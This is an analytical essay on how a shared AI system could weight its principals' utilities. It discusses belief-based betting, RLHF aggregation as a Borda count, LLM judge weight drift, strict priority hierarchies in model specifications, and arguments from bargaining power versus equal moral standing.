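A deal can pass even when people's beliefs differ widely. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks it has a 30% chance and puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He gains on average if the chance is above 1/6, and Agnes gains if there is any chance, so the deal is good for both of them on average whichever estimate is right.

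To apply the second test, we need to know the principals' utilities but not their beliefs. This is useful because, as we saw, principals can gain by misstating their beliefs. But the test only compares pairs of options, so it leaves many policies unranked and doesn't determine which one a robot should follow.

The test's result also depends on which states of the world we list. Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and can swap them for shares in a project. The project pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in one state, and the reverse in a second state. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second, so both want the project, but it fails the test. Now we add a third state, which both think is impossible, in which the project pays each of them 4. The project now passes, because if all three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2.

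Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this in a related proposal by considering only averages of the parties' actual beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if we know some of the parties are wrong, they may all be wrong. Both positions are reasonable, but when one party drafts the contract, I would prefer the narrower range of beliefs, because it stops the drafter from adding a far-fetched possibility to get a bet approved.

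### Markets move wealth in the same way

Markets already give more influence to people with accurate beliefs. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) proved that, under certain conditions, wealth in an efficient market moves over time to the traders who predict best. The main conditions are that people can trade claims on every event, total output stays within limits, and everyone is equally patient.

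We can derive the effect from the formula that Critch's agent maximises. Suppose Alice and Bob divide a fixed amount of grain every day, and each one's utility is the logarithm of the amount they eat that day, added up over the days. An efficient division maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]. After history *h*, let c₁ and c₂ be the amounts they eat. Moving a tiny amount of grain from Bob to Alice changes the weighted sum in proportion to

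w₁P₁(h)/c₁ − w₂P₂(h)/c₂.

At the best division this is zero, so c₁/c₂ = w₁P₁(h) / w₂P₂(h). Alice's share of the grain is therefore exactly her moving weight. If they trade claims on the colours of the candles, Alice will be eating 99.97% of the grain after 60 reds and 40 greens. (If the two were more averse to risk than this, they would make smaller bets and the shares would move more slowly.)

If 60% of the candles really are red, the ratio of Alice's share to Bob's grows by a factor of about 1.08 per candle. Bob can keep up only if he is more patient by the same factor, so that he saves enough to make up for his bad bets. Blume and Easley also showed that when people can't trade claims on everything, traders with worse beliefs can come out ahead.

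This comparison with markets makes letting the weights move seem less strange, but it is weak evidence that doing so is a good idea. "Efficient" here means Pareto optimal by each trader's own beliefs, so anyone who doubts that standard will doubt it for markets too. A better argument for letting good forecasters grow rich is that they then make more of society's investment decisions. But a shared agent makes the decisions itself, so it can get this benefit by giving the good forecaster's beliefs more weight without changing the weights on goals.

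### Losing influence by being wrong

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights in Critch's agent, and 60% of the candles are red. After a hundred candles, Bob's mistaken beliefs about them have reduced his weight to about 0.0003. Because the robot uses that single weight for everything it does, it almost ignores him from then on when it divides a cake, chooses a film or decides whose room to clean.

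The rule does protect people whose beliefs are right. If Bob's beliefs are correct, the chance that Alice's weight ever becomes 100 times his is at most 1%. By his beliefs, the expected value of the ratio P₁(h)/P₂(h) is always 1, even if we stop counting at the first moment it reaches 100, and the average would be more than 1 if the ratio reached 100 more than one time in a hundred. Smaller losses are more common. If the chance of red is 0.4, as Bob thinks, there is still about one chance in eight that after 20 candles the robot will be giving Alice the whole cake. Alice thinks her own beliefs are right, so she expects the rule to protect her instead.

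Doubt also protects a principal's influence. Suppose Bob instead thinks it equally likely that 40% or 60% of candles are red. He then gives any observation at least half the probability Alice gives it, so his weight never falls below 1/3. The robot keeps splitting the cake however many red candles it sees. In general, if Bob gives probability *e* to Alice's being right, his weight can't fall below *e*/(1 + *e*). If *e* is 1%, that minimum is only about 0.01.

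So principals lose nearly everything only if they assign almost no probability to the view that turns out to be right. That makes the outcome seem fairer, because Bob could have admitted that he might be wrong. But he has to put his doubts into the model he gives the robot at the start. A company with a team of statisticians will do this better than a family or a small country, and so will keep more influence.

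Bob also agreed to the rule in advance. He knew what it was and what Alice believed, and he expected to gain. We normally hold adults to their bets, and that seems reason enough to hold Bob to this one when only a cake is at stake. But the usual defence of voluntary deals, that both sides benefit, doesn't apply here. The remaining defence is that people have a right to risk what belongs to them, which is harder to claim for someone who acts on behalf of others. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is most compelling for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. A government that stakes its citizens' share in an AI system on its own forecasts is in a similar position, because citizens who never believed the forecast would lose as much as those who did. I don't think the government's consent justifies that loss, although it may justify giving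 more weight to the better forecaster's beliefs.

### Would the loser keep to the agreement?

A principal with a weight of 0.0003 has almost nothing to lose by leaving. If principals can leave, the agreement has to limit how much they can lose. Suppose Alice and Bob could each leave and bake a cake worth 15 to them. If the robot's cake turns out red, the robot can keep Bob in the agreement by splitting the cake with probability 3/4 and giving it all to Alice with probability 1/4. Bob then gets 15 on average and Alice gets 22.5. If the cake turns out green, the robot swaps their roles.

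Alice and Bob now each expect 0.9 × 22.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.75. This is less than the 27 they expected from the full bet but more than the 20 from always splitting. If each can get *d* alone, the most they can both expect from a bet that the loser will honour is 27 − 0.35*d*, so the bet stops being worthwhile when *d* reaches 20. The limit also makes mistakes less harmful. If the cake is actually red half the time, each gets 18.75 on average, compared with 15 from the full bet.

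The limit has to keep up with what the loser could get by leaving. A nation that had a weak AI programme when it signed the agreement may have a strong one ten years later, and a share that used to be enough won't keep it in. The parties could instead make it impossible to leave. For two nations, that would mean neither could switch the shared system off or build a rival, even after the system had almost stopped serving that nation.

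## Where current AI systems get their weights

So far the principals have known that they were negotiating over weights. Many AI systems already serve groups of people who never negotiated, but these systems still put weights on those people's utilities. For each system, we can ask what unit makes different people's utilities comparable and what standing each person has.

### Donor hearts

Sometimes the designers choose the weights openly. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses the preferences of 26 people to design a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Each person chose between possible results for the whole transplant system, described by six measures: the life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of listed patients who get a transplant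 within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance that hearts travel. After about 40 questions, an algorithm had fitted six coefficients to the person's answers, showing how much they cared about each measure.

The answers don't determine the scale of each person's six coefficients, so before averaging the 26 sets, Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each one so that the squares of its coefficients add up to 1. They note that averaging "requires fixing a common normalization" and that they could instead have scaled each person's coefficients to add up to 1.

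These rules are similar to two described earlier. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so if each person's coefficients add up to 1, their utility also runs from 0 to 1, as in range normalisation. If each person's arrow has the same length, everyone's utility has the same variance, as in variance normalisation, provided that the measures vary independently and by the same amount.

Suppose Alice cares only about life years and Bob cares equally about all six measures. If each person's coefficients add up to 1, Alice's coefficient for life years is 1 and each of Bob's is 1/6, so the averages are 0.58 for life years and 0.08 for each of the others. If each person's arrow has length 1 instead, Alice's coefficient is still 1 but each of Bob's is 0.41. Rescaled to add up to 1, the averages are then 0.41 for life years and 0.12 for each of the others. Equal length therefore favours people who care about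 many things, compared with equal sums, and neither rule is obviously more equal.

In the actual survey, life years had a coefficient of 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28 and distance 0.04. In simulations with data from 2019, a policy optimised for the averaged utility function achieved 95% of what a planner who knew the future could have, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A policy that chose the patient with the most predicted life years to gain achieved 92%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the exact coefficients. The coefficients matter more to particular groups. The life-years policy gave transplants to 60.8% of listed patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 66.2% under the optimised policy.

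The respondents had equal standing, but the researchers recruited them from academic communities and dropped anyone who didn't finish the questions. Patients on the waiting list had no weight as patients, so their interests counted only as far as the respondents cared about them.

### A judge whose weights drift

When a language model scores an answer meant for several people, nobody may have written the weights down. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, studied this with group travel plans. Developers often train a planning model on scores from a second language model, the *judge*. The judge has to estimate how well the plan suits each traveller and also decide how much each traveller counts. Zheng and colleagues take a fixed weighted sum of the travellers' utilities as the ideal score, citing Harsanyi, and write the judge's actual score as

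Σᵢ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε.

Here δᵢ is the judge's error about traveller *i*'s satisfaction, ηᵢ is the drift in that traveller's weight, and ε is any remaining error. The weights add up to 1, so the drifts add up to zero and affect the score only when some travellers are happier with the plan than others. If two travellers have satisfactions of 0.9 and 0.3, and their weights drift from ½ each to 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.66. If both satisfactions were 0.6, the same drift would leave the score unchanged.

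To measure the errors, Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the order, wording or format but not the content. A reliable judge would give every version of a plan the same score. For the medium and good plans, the variance of the scores across versions, averaged over three judge models, rose from 0.59 for groups of two to 1.10 for groups of eight. In one plan for three people, changing the order in which the travellers appeared raised one judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale.

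They then asked one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to state its weights and satisfaction scores separately. With two travellers, drift in the weights typically moved a plan's score by 2.6% of the usual spread between versions. With eight travellers this rose to 14.4%, and in the worst 5% of cases it was 38% or more. But drift in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in the scores, so the judge's satisfaction estimates were the bigger source of instability. These figures come from a single judge model and may not apply to others.

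Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to fix the weights before the judge sees any plan, giving more weight to travellers with harder demands. In their illustration, A has four strict requirements and two soft ones, B has only two soft ones, and C has two of each, so their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan with satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 for A, B and C gets 0.72 overall with equal weights but 0.55 with these. The unit is the judge's satisfaction score, and a traveller's standing depends on how much they ask for. This stops the planner from pleasing only the travellers who are easy to satisfy, but it also rewards making demands. If B added four strict requirements, the formula would raise B's weight from 0.09 to 0.42.

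A model trained on these scores outperformed one trained on a judge's overall scores in group utility (7.07 against 6.50) and on a fairness measure (49.8 against 46.4). The two scoring methods also estimated satisfaction differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed weights contributed.

### What pooled human feedback does

Many chatbots get their behaviour partly from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a *reward model* that scores each answer, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses a version of Harsanyi's theorem that treats users symmetrically to explain why the reward should be the sum of their utilities. But simply pooling everyone's comparisons doesn't give that sum.

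The usual method, the *Bradley–Terry model*, assumes that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that when people disagree, the fitted rewards rank answers by their *Borda count*, a voting score.

We can see why from the condition for the best fit. Suppose the labellers compare every pair equally often, and let P(a, b) be the share of labels that prefer *a* to *b*. At the best fit, raising or lowering r(a) slightly can't help, which requires that

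Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a, b).

The right-hand side is the sum of *a*'s win rates against its opponents, which is its Borda count. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie on both sides, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer. So the answer with the higher Borda count also has the higher reward.

Suppose 60% of the labels come from people who rank answer A first, B second and C last, and 40% from people who rank B first, C second and A last. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its win rates add up to 1.4. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most labels comparing the two favor A. Without C, the model would have scored A higher.

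The unit is one place in a person's ranking. The count is the same whether the first group finds B almost as good as A or almost as bad as C, a difference that would greatly affect a sum of utilities. If people sometimes answer at random, the unit is also smaller for careless labellers. Someone who picks at random a third of the time has two thirds as much effect as someone who never does.

A person's weight depends on how many labels they supply. If the first group supplies a share *s* of the labels, A's total is 2*s* and B's is 2 − *s*, so A wins when *s* is above 2/3. The number of people in each group makes no difference. A company that pays one contractor for twice as many labels doubles that contractor's weight, perhaps without noticing.

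Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025) use a Borda count on purpose in *Lark*. Their system generates strategies for a group of simulated stakeholders, and each stakeholder's ranking counts in proportion to an "influence weight". They present the method as a way to avoid comparing utilities between people, but it makes such a comparison by treating one place in any stakeholder's ranking as worth the same as one place in anyone else's.

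*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit any pattern, whereas real training uses sparse data and one model for many different questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a worse failure, which Ge and colleagues proved in 2024. If the reward must be a linear function of a few features of each answer, the fitted model can rank one answer above another even though every labeller prefers the second. The two answers in the proof are almost identical, so the labellers' preferences about other answers can affect the fit more than their preference between these two. No positively weighted sum of the labellers' utilities could produce that ranking.

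*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that, after ordinary training, giving more weight to some sources of labels would raise users' total welfare, while giving more to others would lower it. Training makes these effects cancel only on average.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

Developers could choose the voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training objectives that approximate other rules, including Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others each one beats by a majority. In the example with three answers, Copeland's rule picks A because A beats both B and C. This restores majority rule but, like the Borda count, ignores how strongly people feel.

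Other methods fit a separate reward model for each group and then combine the rewards. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes work by Zhong and colleagues from 2024 that trains one policy to maximise the sum of the groups' rewards, the Nash product or the lowest reward. Among the methods that *Projection Optimization* (2025) cites is MaxMin-RLHF, which, as its name suggests, maximises the minimum. (*Nash learning from human feedback* is something else. As *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) explains, it looks for the equilibrium of a game between two players, an idea that also bears Nash's name.)

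Separate reward models make each group's standing explicit, but the numbers still need a common scale. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so nothing in the comparisons fixes a group's zero. Suppose group 1's rewards for two answers are 2 and 5, and group 2's are 4 and 3. If we subtract 3 from both of group 2's rewards, they fit that group's comparisons exactly as well, but two of the three objectives change their choice:

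| Objective | Original rewards | After subtracting 3 for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| sum | answer 2 (8 against 6) | answer 2 (5 against 3) |
| product | answer 2 (15 against 8) | answer 1 (2 against 0) |
| lower of the two | answer 2 (3 against 2) | answer 1 (1 against 0) |

So a developer who maximises the product or the minimum of the groups' rewards has to choose a zero point for each group. One candidate is the reward each group gives the model's answers before this training, which would serve as an outside option.

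*Who Should We Listen to More?* addresses an earlier step, how to divide a labelling budget among people, and evaluates each division by how well the resulting labels serve each person. This is a sensible place to intervene, because in pooled training the division of the budget determines how much weight each person gets.

Sometimes the system doesn't need to compromise between people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that a guarantee about average welfare across the whole population doesn't carry over to subgroups, but that chatbots with user accounts can give different answers to different people. If Alice wants short answers and Bob wants long ones, each can have what they want. This doesn't help when Alice and Bob share a robot that has only one cake to divide between them.

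### What alignment training did to a model's priorities

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) measured which stakeholders a trained model favours. Park compared Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after the training that makes it follow instructions and behave acceptably. Each version ranked five stakeholders 50 times for each of eight business decisions. In one decision, about how to cut costs, shareholders asked for aggressive cuts, employees wanted no layoffs, customers wanted the same quality of service, the local community wanted to keep its jobs, and sustainability advocates wanted to protect their programmes.

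Park turned each ranking into weights by giving the first stakeholder 5 points, the second 4 and so on, then dividing by the total of 15. After training, the model put shareholders first in 28% of its rankings, down from 69%, and customers first in 42%, up from 8%. Based on average positions, the shareholders' weight fell from 0.28 to 0.20 and the customers' weight rose from 0.21 to 0.27. Park resampled the rankings 1,000 times to compute 95% intervals for these changes, and the shifts for shareholders, customers and employees were statistically significant.

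The training changed which stakeholder came first but made the weights only slightly more equal. Park measures imbalance by adding up how far each stakeholder's weight is from an equal share of 0.2. This total was 0.316 before training and 0.300 after. A model that always gave the same strict ranking would score 0.4, so both versions were closer to a fixed ranking than to equal weights.

Park set out to measure standing, using a points system. The system assumes that the gap between first and second place is as large as the gap between fourth and fifth, and it can't give anybody a weight above 1/3. So we can't tell from these numbers how large a loss for employees the model would accept in return for a given gain for shareholders. The two versions are also small by current standards, and larger models may behave differently.

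### Strict priority is not a weight

Developers also publish rules that put some principals above others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out a chain of command in which the company's own rules override the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions override the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that build on its models, then to users. This isn't a strict hierarchy, since users have some protections that a business can't remove.

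No fixed weights can reproduce a strict priority order in every case, even if the top weight is very large. Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that serves the shop first and uses the customer's interests only to break ties. One answer is worth 50.001 to the shop and 0 to the customer, and another is worth 50 to the shop and 80 to the customer. Under strict priority, the assistant gives the first answer. A weighted sum ranks that answer higher only if the shop's weight is more than 80,000 times the customer's. For any ratio, the second answer would rank higher if the shop's advantage from the first were small enough. A weight of zero for the customer doesn't work either, because the assistant would then stop using the customer's interests to break ties.

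If there are only finitely many outcomes and no gambles, a large enough ratio of weights reproduces strict priority. With gambles, no ratio is large enough, because strict priority favors any chance of a small benefit to the shop, even one in a billion, over a certain and large benefit to the customer. Strict priority respects every unanimous preference, so it satisfies the Pareto conditions, but it violates continuity, one of the conditions for consistent preferences.

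A practical advantage of strict priority is that the assistant can work from the shop's and the customer's preferences without a common unit for comparing their gains. The published rules mostly rank instructions, so a business doesn't automatically get priority on matters where it has given no instruction.

Park describes a similar order for commercial models. The vendor sets limits through training, the organisation that buys the model writes its prompts, and users ask questions. Neither the organisation nor the users can relax the vendor's limits. Park tested how firm those limits are with 20 business choices, such as whether to halt food production over rising but legal contamination. Each had a cautious option and one that served the organisation better. Park then added pressure to the prompt, such as a warning that bankruptcy was near, and checked whether the model's majority recommendation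 changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its recommendation in 1 of 60 cases and GPT-5 mini in 15 of 60. Neither did so on questions of physical safety or honesty.

A model that gives safety strict priority would refuse to switch, but so would one that gives it a large enough finite weight. Park's prompts either included a pressure or left it out, so they can't distinguish the two. We could test this by raising the stakes step by step, from a day's lost sales to the loss of the whole company. If the model switches at some point, the stakes at that point show roughly how much it weighs safety against the company's interests.

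## Should power or equal standing set the weights?

The rules so far would each have Alice and Bob build a different robot, and neither has to accept the rule the other prefers. To choose a rule, people mostly appeal to power or to equality. Some argue that the weights must reflect what each party could get without a deal, because otherwise they won't make one. Others argue that everyone's interests matter equally, so power shouldn't affect the weights.

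### The argument from power

The argument has three premises:

1. A shared AI will exist only if everyone who could stop it, by leaving or by force, expects to do at least as well with it as without it.
2. Every efficient agreement maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, for some weights.
3. If the weights leave someone who could stop the AI worse off than their outside option, that person will stop it, however fair the weights are.

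So anyone who wants a shared AI must choose weights that respect the outside options of those who could stop it. The first premise comes from Critch, who warns that the parties will get separate machines unless sharing one is attractive enough. None of the premises is a moral claim, so someone who thinks all people matter equally can accept all three.

The argument assumes that the shared AI is worth having. Critch thinks it is because he fears an arms race. But if two dictators wanted a shared system to keep their populations quiet, we would have no reason to help them find weights that suit them both.

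The first premise is about what people expect. In the comments on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a commenter replying to Wei Dai says that an AI may leave some people worse off as long as nobody can tell in advance who they will be. Dai answers that this must hold even for people who know every detail of how the AI works. Otherwise each person's best plan is to study the design and try to shut the project down if they would lose. So outside options matter for as long as people can still learn something and act on it.

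The premise also covers unselfish interests. If Alice would hate to eat her own cake while Bob goes hungry, she gets less utility from baking alone and will accept less from the robot.

### Power as a limit and power as a measure

Suppose Alice can get 15 alone and Bob can get nothing. The efficient deals she will accept run from (15, 22.5) to (30, 0). The equal split at (20, 20) is among them, so the argument from power gives her no reason to refuse equal weights. Now suppose she can get 25 alone. The efficient deals she will accept run from (25, 10) to (30, 0), and her weight has to be at least 2/3. The robot can no longer split the cake every time, and Bob can get at most 10.

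In both cases her outside option removes part of the frontier, and the three premises don't choose between the deals that remain. To get any further, the argument needs another premise:

4. Among the deals that everyone would accept, the weights should favour whoever has the better outside option.

The Nash solution does this. If Alice can get 15 alone, it gives her 22.5, although she would have accepted 20. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the disagreement point has two effects in bargaining theory. It excludes deals that leave a party worse off than no deal, and it strengthens the position of a party that gains little from agreeing. The first three premises justify only the first of these effects.

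One defence of the fourth premise is that rational bargainers would reach such a deal, but someone designing a robot for Alice and Bob, or arbitrating between them, doesn't have to copy what bargainers would do. Stability is a better reason. If Alice gets exactly 25 from the robot, she will leave as soon as her own oven improves slightly. This justifies giving her a safety margin above her minimum, but the margin could be much smaller than the 2.5 she gets from the Nash solution.

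Bargaining theorists have also modelled power as a constraint on agreements. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining among several parties when some of them could form a group and leave the rest. Like Nash's, their solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get with no agreement. What a group could get on its own only constrains the agreement and isn't subtracted from the group's payoffs.

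To see the difference, suppose three companies can share 90 hours of computing time, each values every hour equally, and a company on its own gets nothing. Companies A and C could also leave B out and divide a smaller number of hours between themselves. We can treat this threat as a constraint, or we can treat an equal share of those hours as A's and C's outside options and subtract it before applying Nash's formula:

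| Hours A and C could get without B | Threat as a constraint (A, B, C) | Threat subtracted (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30, 30, 30 | 38.3, 13.3, 38.3 |
| 70 | 35, 20, 35 | 41.7, 6.7, 41.7 |

Under the constraint, A and C's threat to leave with 50 hours changes nothing, because they already get 60 between them. If we subtract the threat instead, B loses more than half its share, even though A and C would be worse off if they carried out the threat.

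The limit is tighter in some cases than in others. If Alice can get 25 alone and Bob can get 9, she must end up with between 25 and 25.5. The outside options then nearly determine the deal, but the parties have almost nothing to gain from making it. If working separately would be a disaster for both, leaving each with only 2, Alice could end up with anything from 2 to 29. Critch's arms race is more like this second case. So the argument from power narrows the choice of weights least when both parties most need a shared AI.

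### The argument from equal standing

The moral argument also has three premises:

1. Interests count the same, whoever has them.
2. What someone could get alone, or how badly they could hurt others, is no evidence of how much their interests matter.
3. The objective of a powerful AI will affect people long after the balance of power that produced it has changed, so it should follow their moral claims.

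It follows that each principal's interests should have equal standing in the objective.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, defends something like the second premise. He thinks any conception of justice must order conflicting claims. Trial by combat would order them by who wins, but he rejects it because people adopt principles of justice to avoid relying on force and cunning. He concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

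His example comes from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who used game theory to divide evenings between two musicians who can't play at the same time without spoiling each other's music. Matthew plays the trumpet and would rather both play than neither. Luke plays the piano and prefers silence to both playing at once. Matthew can therefore threaten to play anyway, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then imagines that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. On the same analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to drum whenever he liked. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong, and that the analysis lacks a starting point that is acceptable "from a moral point of view".

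Amartya Sen, whom Rawls cites, made a similar objection to the Nash solution in 1970. Sen's example was a labour market with high unemployment, where workers accept terrible pay because they may starve without a job. This bargain isn't good just because we may be right to predict it. The Nash solution can also leave these workers worse off, because it gives less to cautious bargainers, and people who might starve have good reason to be cautious.

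Rawls's procedure removes bargaining power. The parties choose principles without knowing their wealth, talents or social position. Rawls identifies the no-agreement point with general egoism, where everyone pursues their own interests as they please. But nobody knows how they in particular would fare there, so nobody can use the threat of no agreement to ask for more.

Rawls's later *Justice as Fairness* supports the third premise. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage in which Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate the "bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time within any society", because he doesn't want accidents of the past to affect principles that will govern the future. The same concern applies to a robot. If Alice gets a weight of 2/3 because she has an oven, and the oven breaks after a year, the robot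 may go on favouring her for another thirty years.

The parties could renegotiate whenever their outside options change, but then they would always have a reason to invest in ovens they don't need. Equal standing avoids both problems, as long as the parties stay in the agreement.

### Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's reasons

On Arbital, Yudkowsky's main reason for including everyone is that a builder shouldn't be "a jerk". He rejects the argument that every choice of goals for the AI is somebody's choice and so equally selfish, which would mean the builder might as well become emperor. He thinks some options are still less obnoxious than others. An AI that serves only the builder's friends, for example, treats everyone else badly. About the least obnoxious option he can think of is to extrapolate what everyone would want and do what they would agree on.

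He also considers how Alice could persuade three other people to support an AI that follows her wishes instead of Bob's. She can't simply appeal to morality, because Bob can do the same. She has to convince them that her considered wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are, but then they may as well ask for an AI that includes their own wishes too.

This explains why it is hard to win support for putting one person first, but it is less clear why the supporters would choose *equal* weights. If Alice needs the support of an engineer and a minister but not of a farmer, she, the engineer and the minister could agree on equal weights for themselves and none for the farmer. The farmer's claim then rests on the point about not treating people badly.

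In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gives a reason that does cover the farmer. Building such a system would put everyone on Earth at risk, whether or not they had any say in it, so fairness requires at least that everyone gets a share of the benefits. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone can threaten to do. But the share need not be equal, so the argument supports a guaranteed minimum more directly than equal weights.

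### People who can't threaten anyone

The argument from power gives no weight to anyone who can't stop the AI, such as infants, the very poor and animals. Its defenders can reply that powerful people care about some of them, and that parents, for example, will demand good treatment for their children.

A small number of people who care enough can also protect those who have no weight. Suppose the AI gives 100 people equal weight. Five would each gain 30 from a rule that protects animals, and the other 95 would each lose 1. The gains add up to 150 and the losses to 95, so the AI adopts the rule. Yudkowsky expects a few strong objectors to be decisive in a similar way, because he doubts that most people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists.

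But this protection lasts only as long as enough people with weight want it. If two of the five join the majority, the gains fall to 90 and the losses rise to 97, and the animals lose their protection although their interests haven't changed. If the animals' interests had equal standing, their weight wouldn't depend on how many humans sympathise.

Yudkowsky isn't consistent about whether moral or practical reasons decide who counts. He would include young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems cruel and because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. He also says that their relatives might take offence otherwise, and that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary to agree on. But he points out that animals aren't sponsoring the project, allowing it to go ahead or likely to get angry about being left out. The same is true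 of an infant in an isolated tribe, so if that is a good reason to give animals no weight, only the moral reasons support including the infant.

He has better reasons not to give animals a vote. If we build animals into the objective and are wrong about their moral importance, the mistake is permanent, whereas people's extrapolated wishes would take animals into account if people really ought to care about them. Animals' extrapolated preferences might also be very strange, but this is only an objection to using their preferences, since we can count an animal's suffering without letting it vote on the future of the world.

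### Agreements that the strong abandon

If Alice can get 25 alone and Bob insists on equal weights, the robot offers her 20 and she leaves. Bob then gets 0, when he could have had as much as 10. This is a bad result even by the standard of equal standing, since the utilities add up to 35 at (25, 10) and to only 25 if she leaves. So people who treat equal standing as a goal for outcomes should sometimes accept unequal weights. Someone who treats it as a rule about which agreements are respectable can still refuse, but refusing leaves Bob worse off.

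Powerful people might well leave a project that gave everyone equal weight. One commenter on the forum post says that many people involved in AI think they deserve more than one seven-billionth of the future, including most of those with the skills or money to bring it about. Another replies that AI projects are team efforts, so these people will have to compromise over values anyway. Elsewhere in the thread, someone suspects that giving weight only to people who worked on or supported the project would be a terrible way to motivate them. If so, talented people might be more willing to support a project that gives weight to everyone than one that gives weight only to those who helped.

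We can also change the outside options. Suppose a law requires a licence to bake alone, and the cost of getting one reduces Alice's outside option from 25 to 15. She will now accept an equal split. Governments could do the same by regulating private AI projects, and might have good reasons unrelated to bargaining, such as safety. Critch takes the outside options as given, but a company's outside options depend partly on political decisions. Rival nations usually have no authority above them that can change theirs.

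The conflict may also shrink if the AI creates enormous wealth. Someone who wants only a comfortable life needs a tiny fraction of it, so equal weights would leave even a rich person better off than they are now. A commenter on Arbital accepts this for people who want happy, normal lives, but points out that many people care about what happens in the whole world. Dai's paperclip party needs 90% of the universe, so a small share is no use to it, however large the universe is.

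### Advantages gained by wrongdoing

Some people have good outside options because they did something wrong, like the kidnapper who would be worse off if the AI freed the person he had enslaved. Rawls's objection applies to the fourth premise here. If a better outside option is supposed to earn someone a higher weight, then how they got that option matters, and no one earns a higher weight by committing a crime.

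The objection doesn't apply to power as a limit on what the builders can do. If the kidnapper can stop the project, he can do so whatever we think of him. The builders must accept his terms, remove his power first or go without the AI. Accepting his terms may be the least bad choice in a single case, but it encourages others to take hostages before the next negotiation.

A commenter on the forum post suggests that the AI could give less weight to people who kill opponents, or have many children, to increase their side's share. The commenter calls this a "dumb solution" because nobody knows how to define justice precisely enough. Two nations would have the same difficulty if they tried to exclude everything either had gained unjustly, since they would first have to settle centuries of disputes. Disregarding only what a party gains by force or threats after the negotiations begin would be more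 practical.

Ignoring the status quo isn't neutral either. The Arbital commenter imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk about it. The commenter could divide all resources equally or leave everything as it is, and people would justifiably object to both. Some wealth comes from theft and some from work, and an equal division treats them alike.

There may be ways to reward contributions without changing the weights. If Alice paid three quarters of the robot's price, Bob can pay her back, or she can have the first hundred cakes. A weight of ¾ for as long as the robot runs is a reward with no upper limit, and its value grows as the robot becomes more capable.

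### What "equal" leaves open

Even with equal standing, the parties must choose a common unit of utility, and power can influence that choice. If Alice can get 25 alone, she might agree to equal standing as long as the parties measure her utility in a unit that doubles her numbers. Her weight on the original scale is then 2/3, exactly what her outside option requires.

The forum thread also mentions that someone could insist on a normalisation that blatantly favours them, and no objective standard would show that it was biased. This is harder to do if the parties agree on a rule before they know what the AI will decide about, because each then has less idea which rule will favour it.

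The parties also have to decide whether to treat principals or people as equals. If a nation of 90 million and a nation of 10 million get equal weights, each citizen of the smaller one counts nine times as much as each citizen of the larger. Since the argument begins with people's interests, it supports weights in proportion to population, but a small nation with a good outside option may refuse them.

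People's preferences can also differ from their interests. Let *a* stand for the utility Alice gets from her own cake and *b* for Bob's from his. Suppose Alice cares about them both equally, so her utility function is (*a* + *b*)/2, while Bob cares only about himself, so his is *b*. Equal weights then give

½ × (*a* + *b*)/2 + ½ × *b* = ¼*a* + ¾*b*.

Alice's cake now has a weight of ¼, below the threshold of 1/3, so the robot gives everything to Bob. (Range normalisation over the three outcomes would restore the split, but only because the even division is Alice's favourite.) In this case, equal weights on preferences leave Alice with no cake because she is generous.

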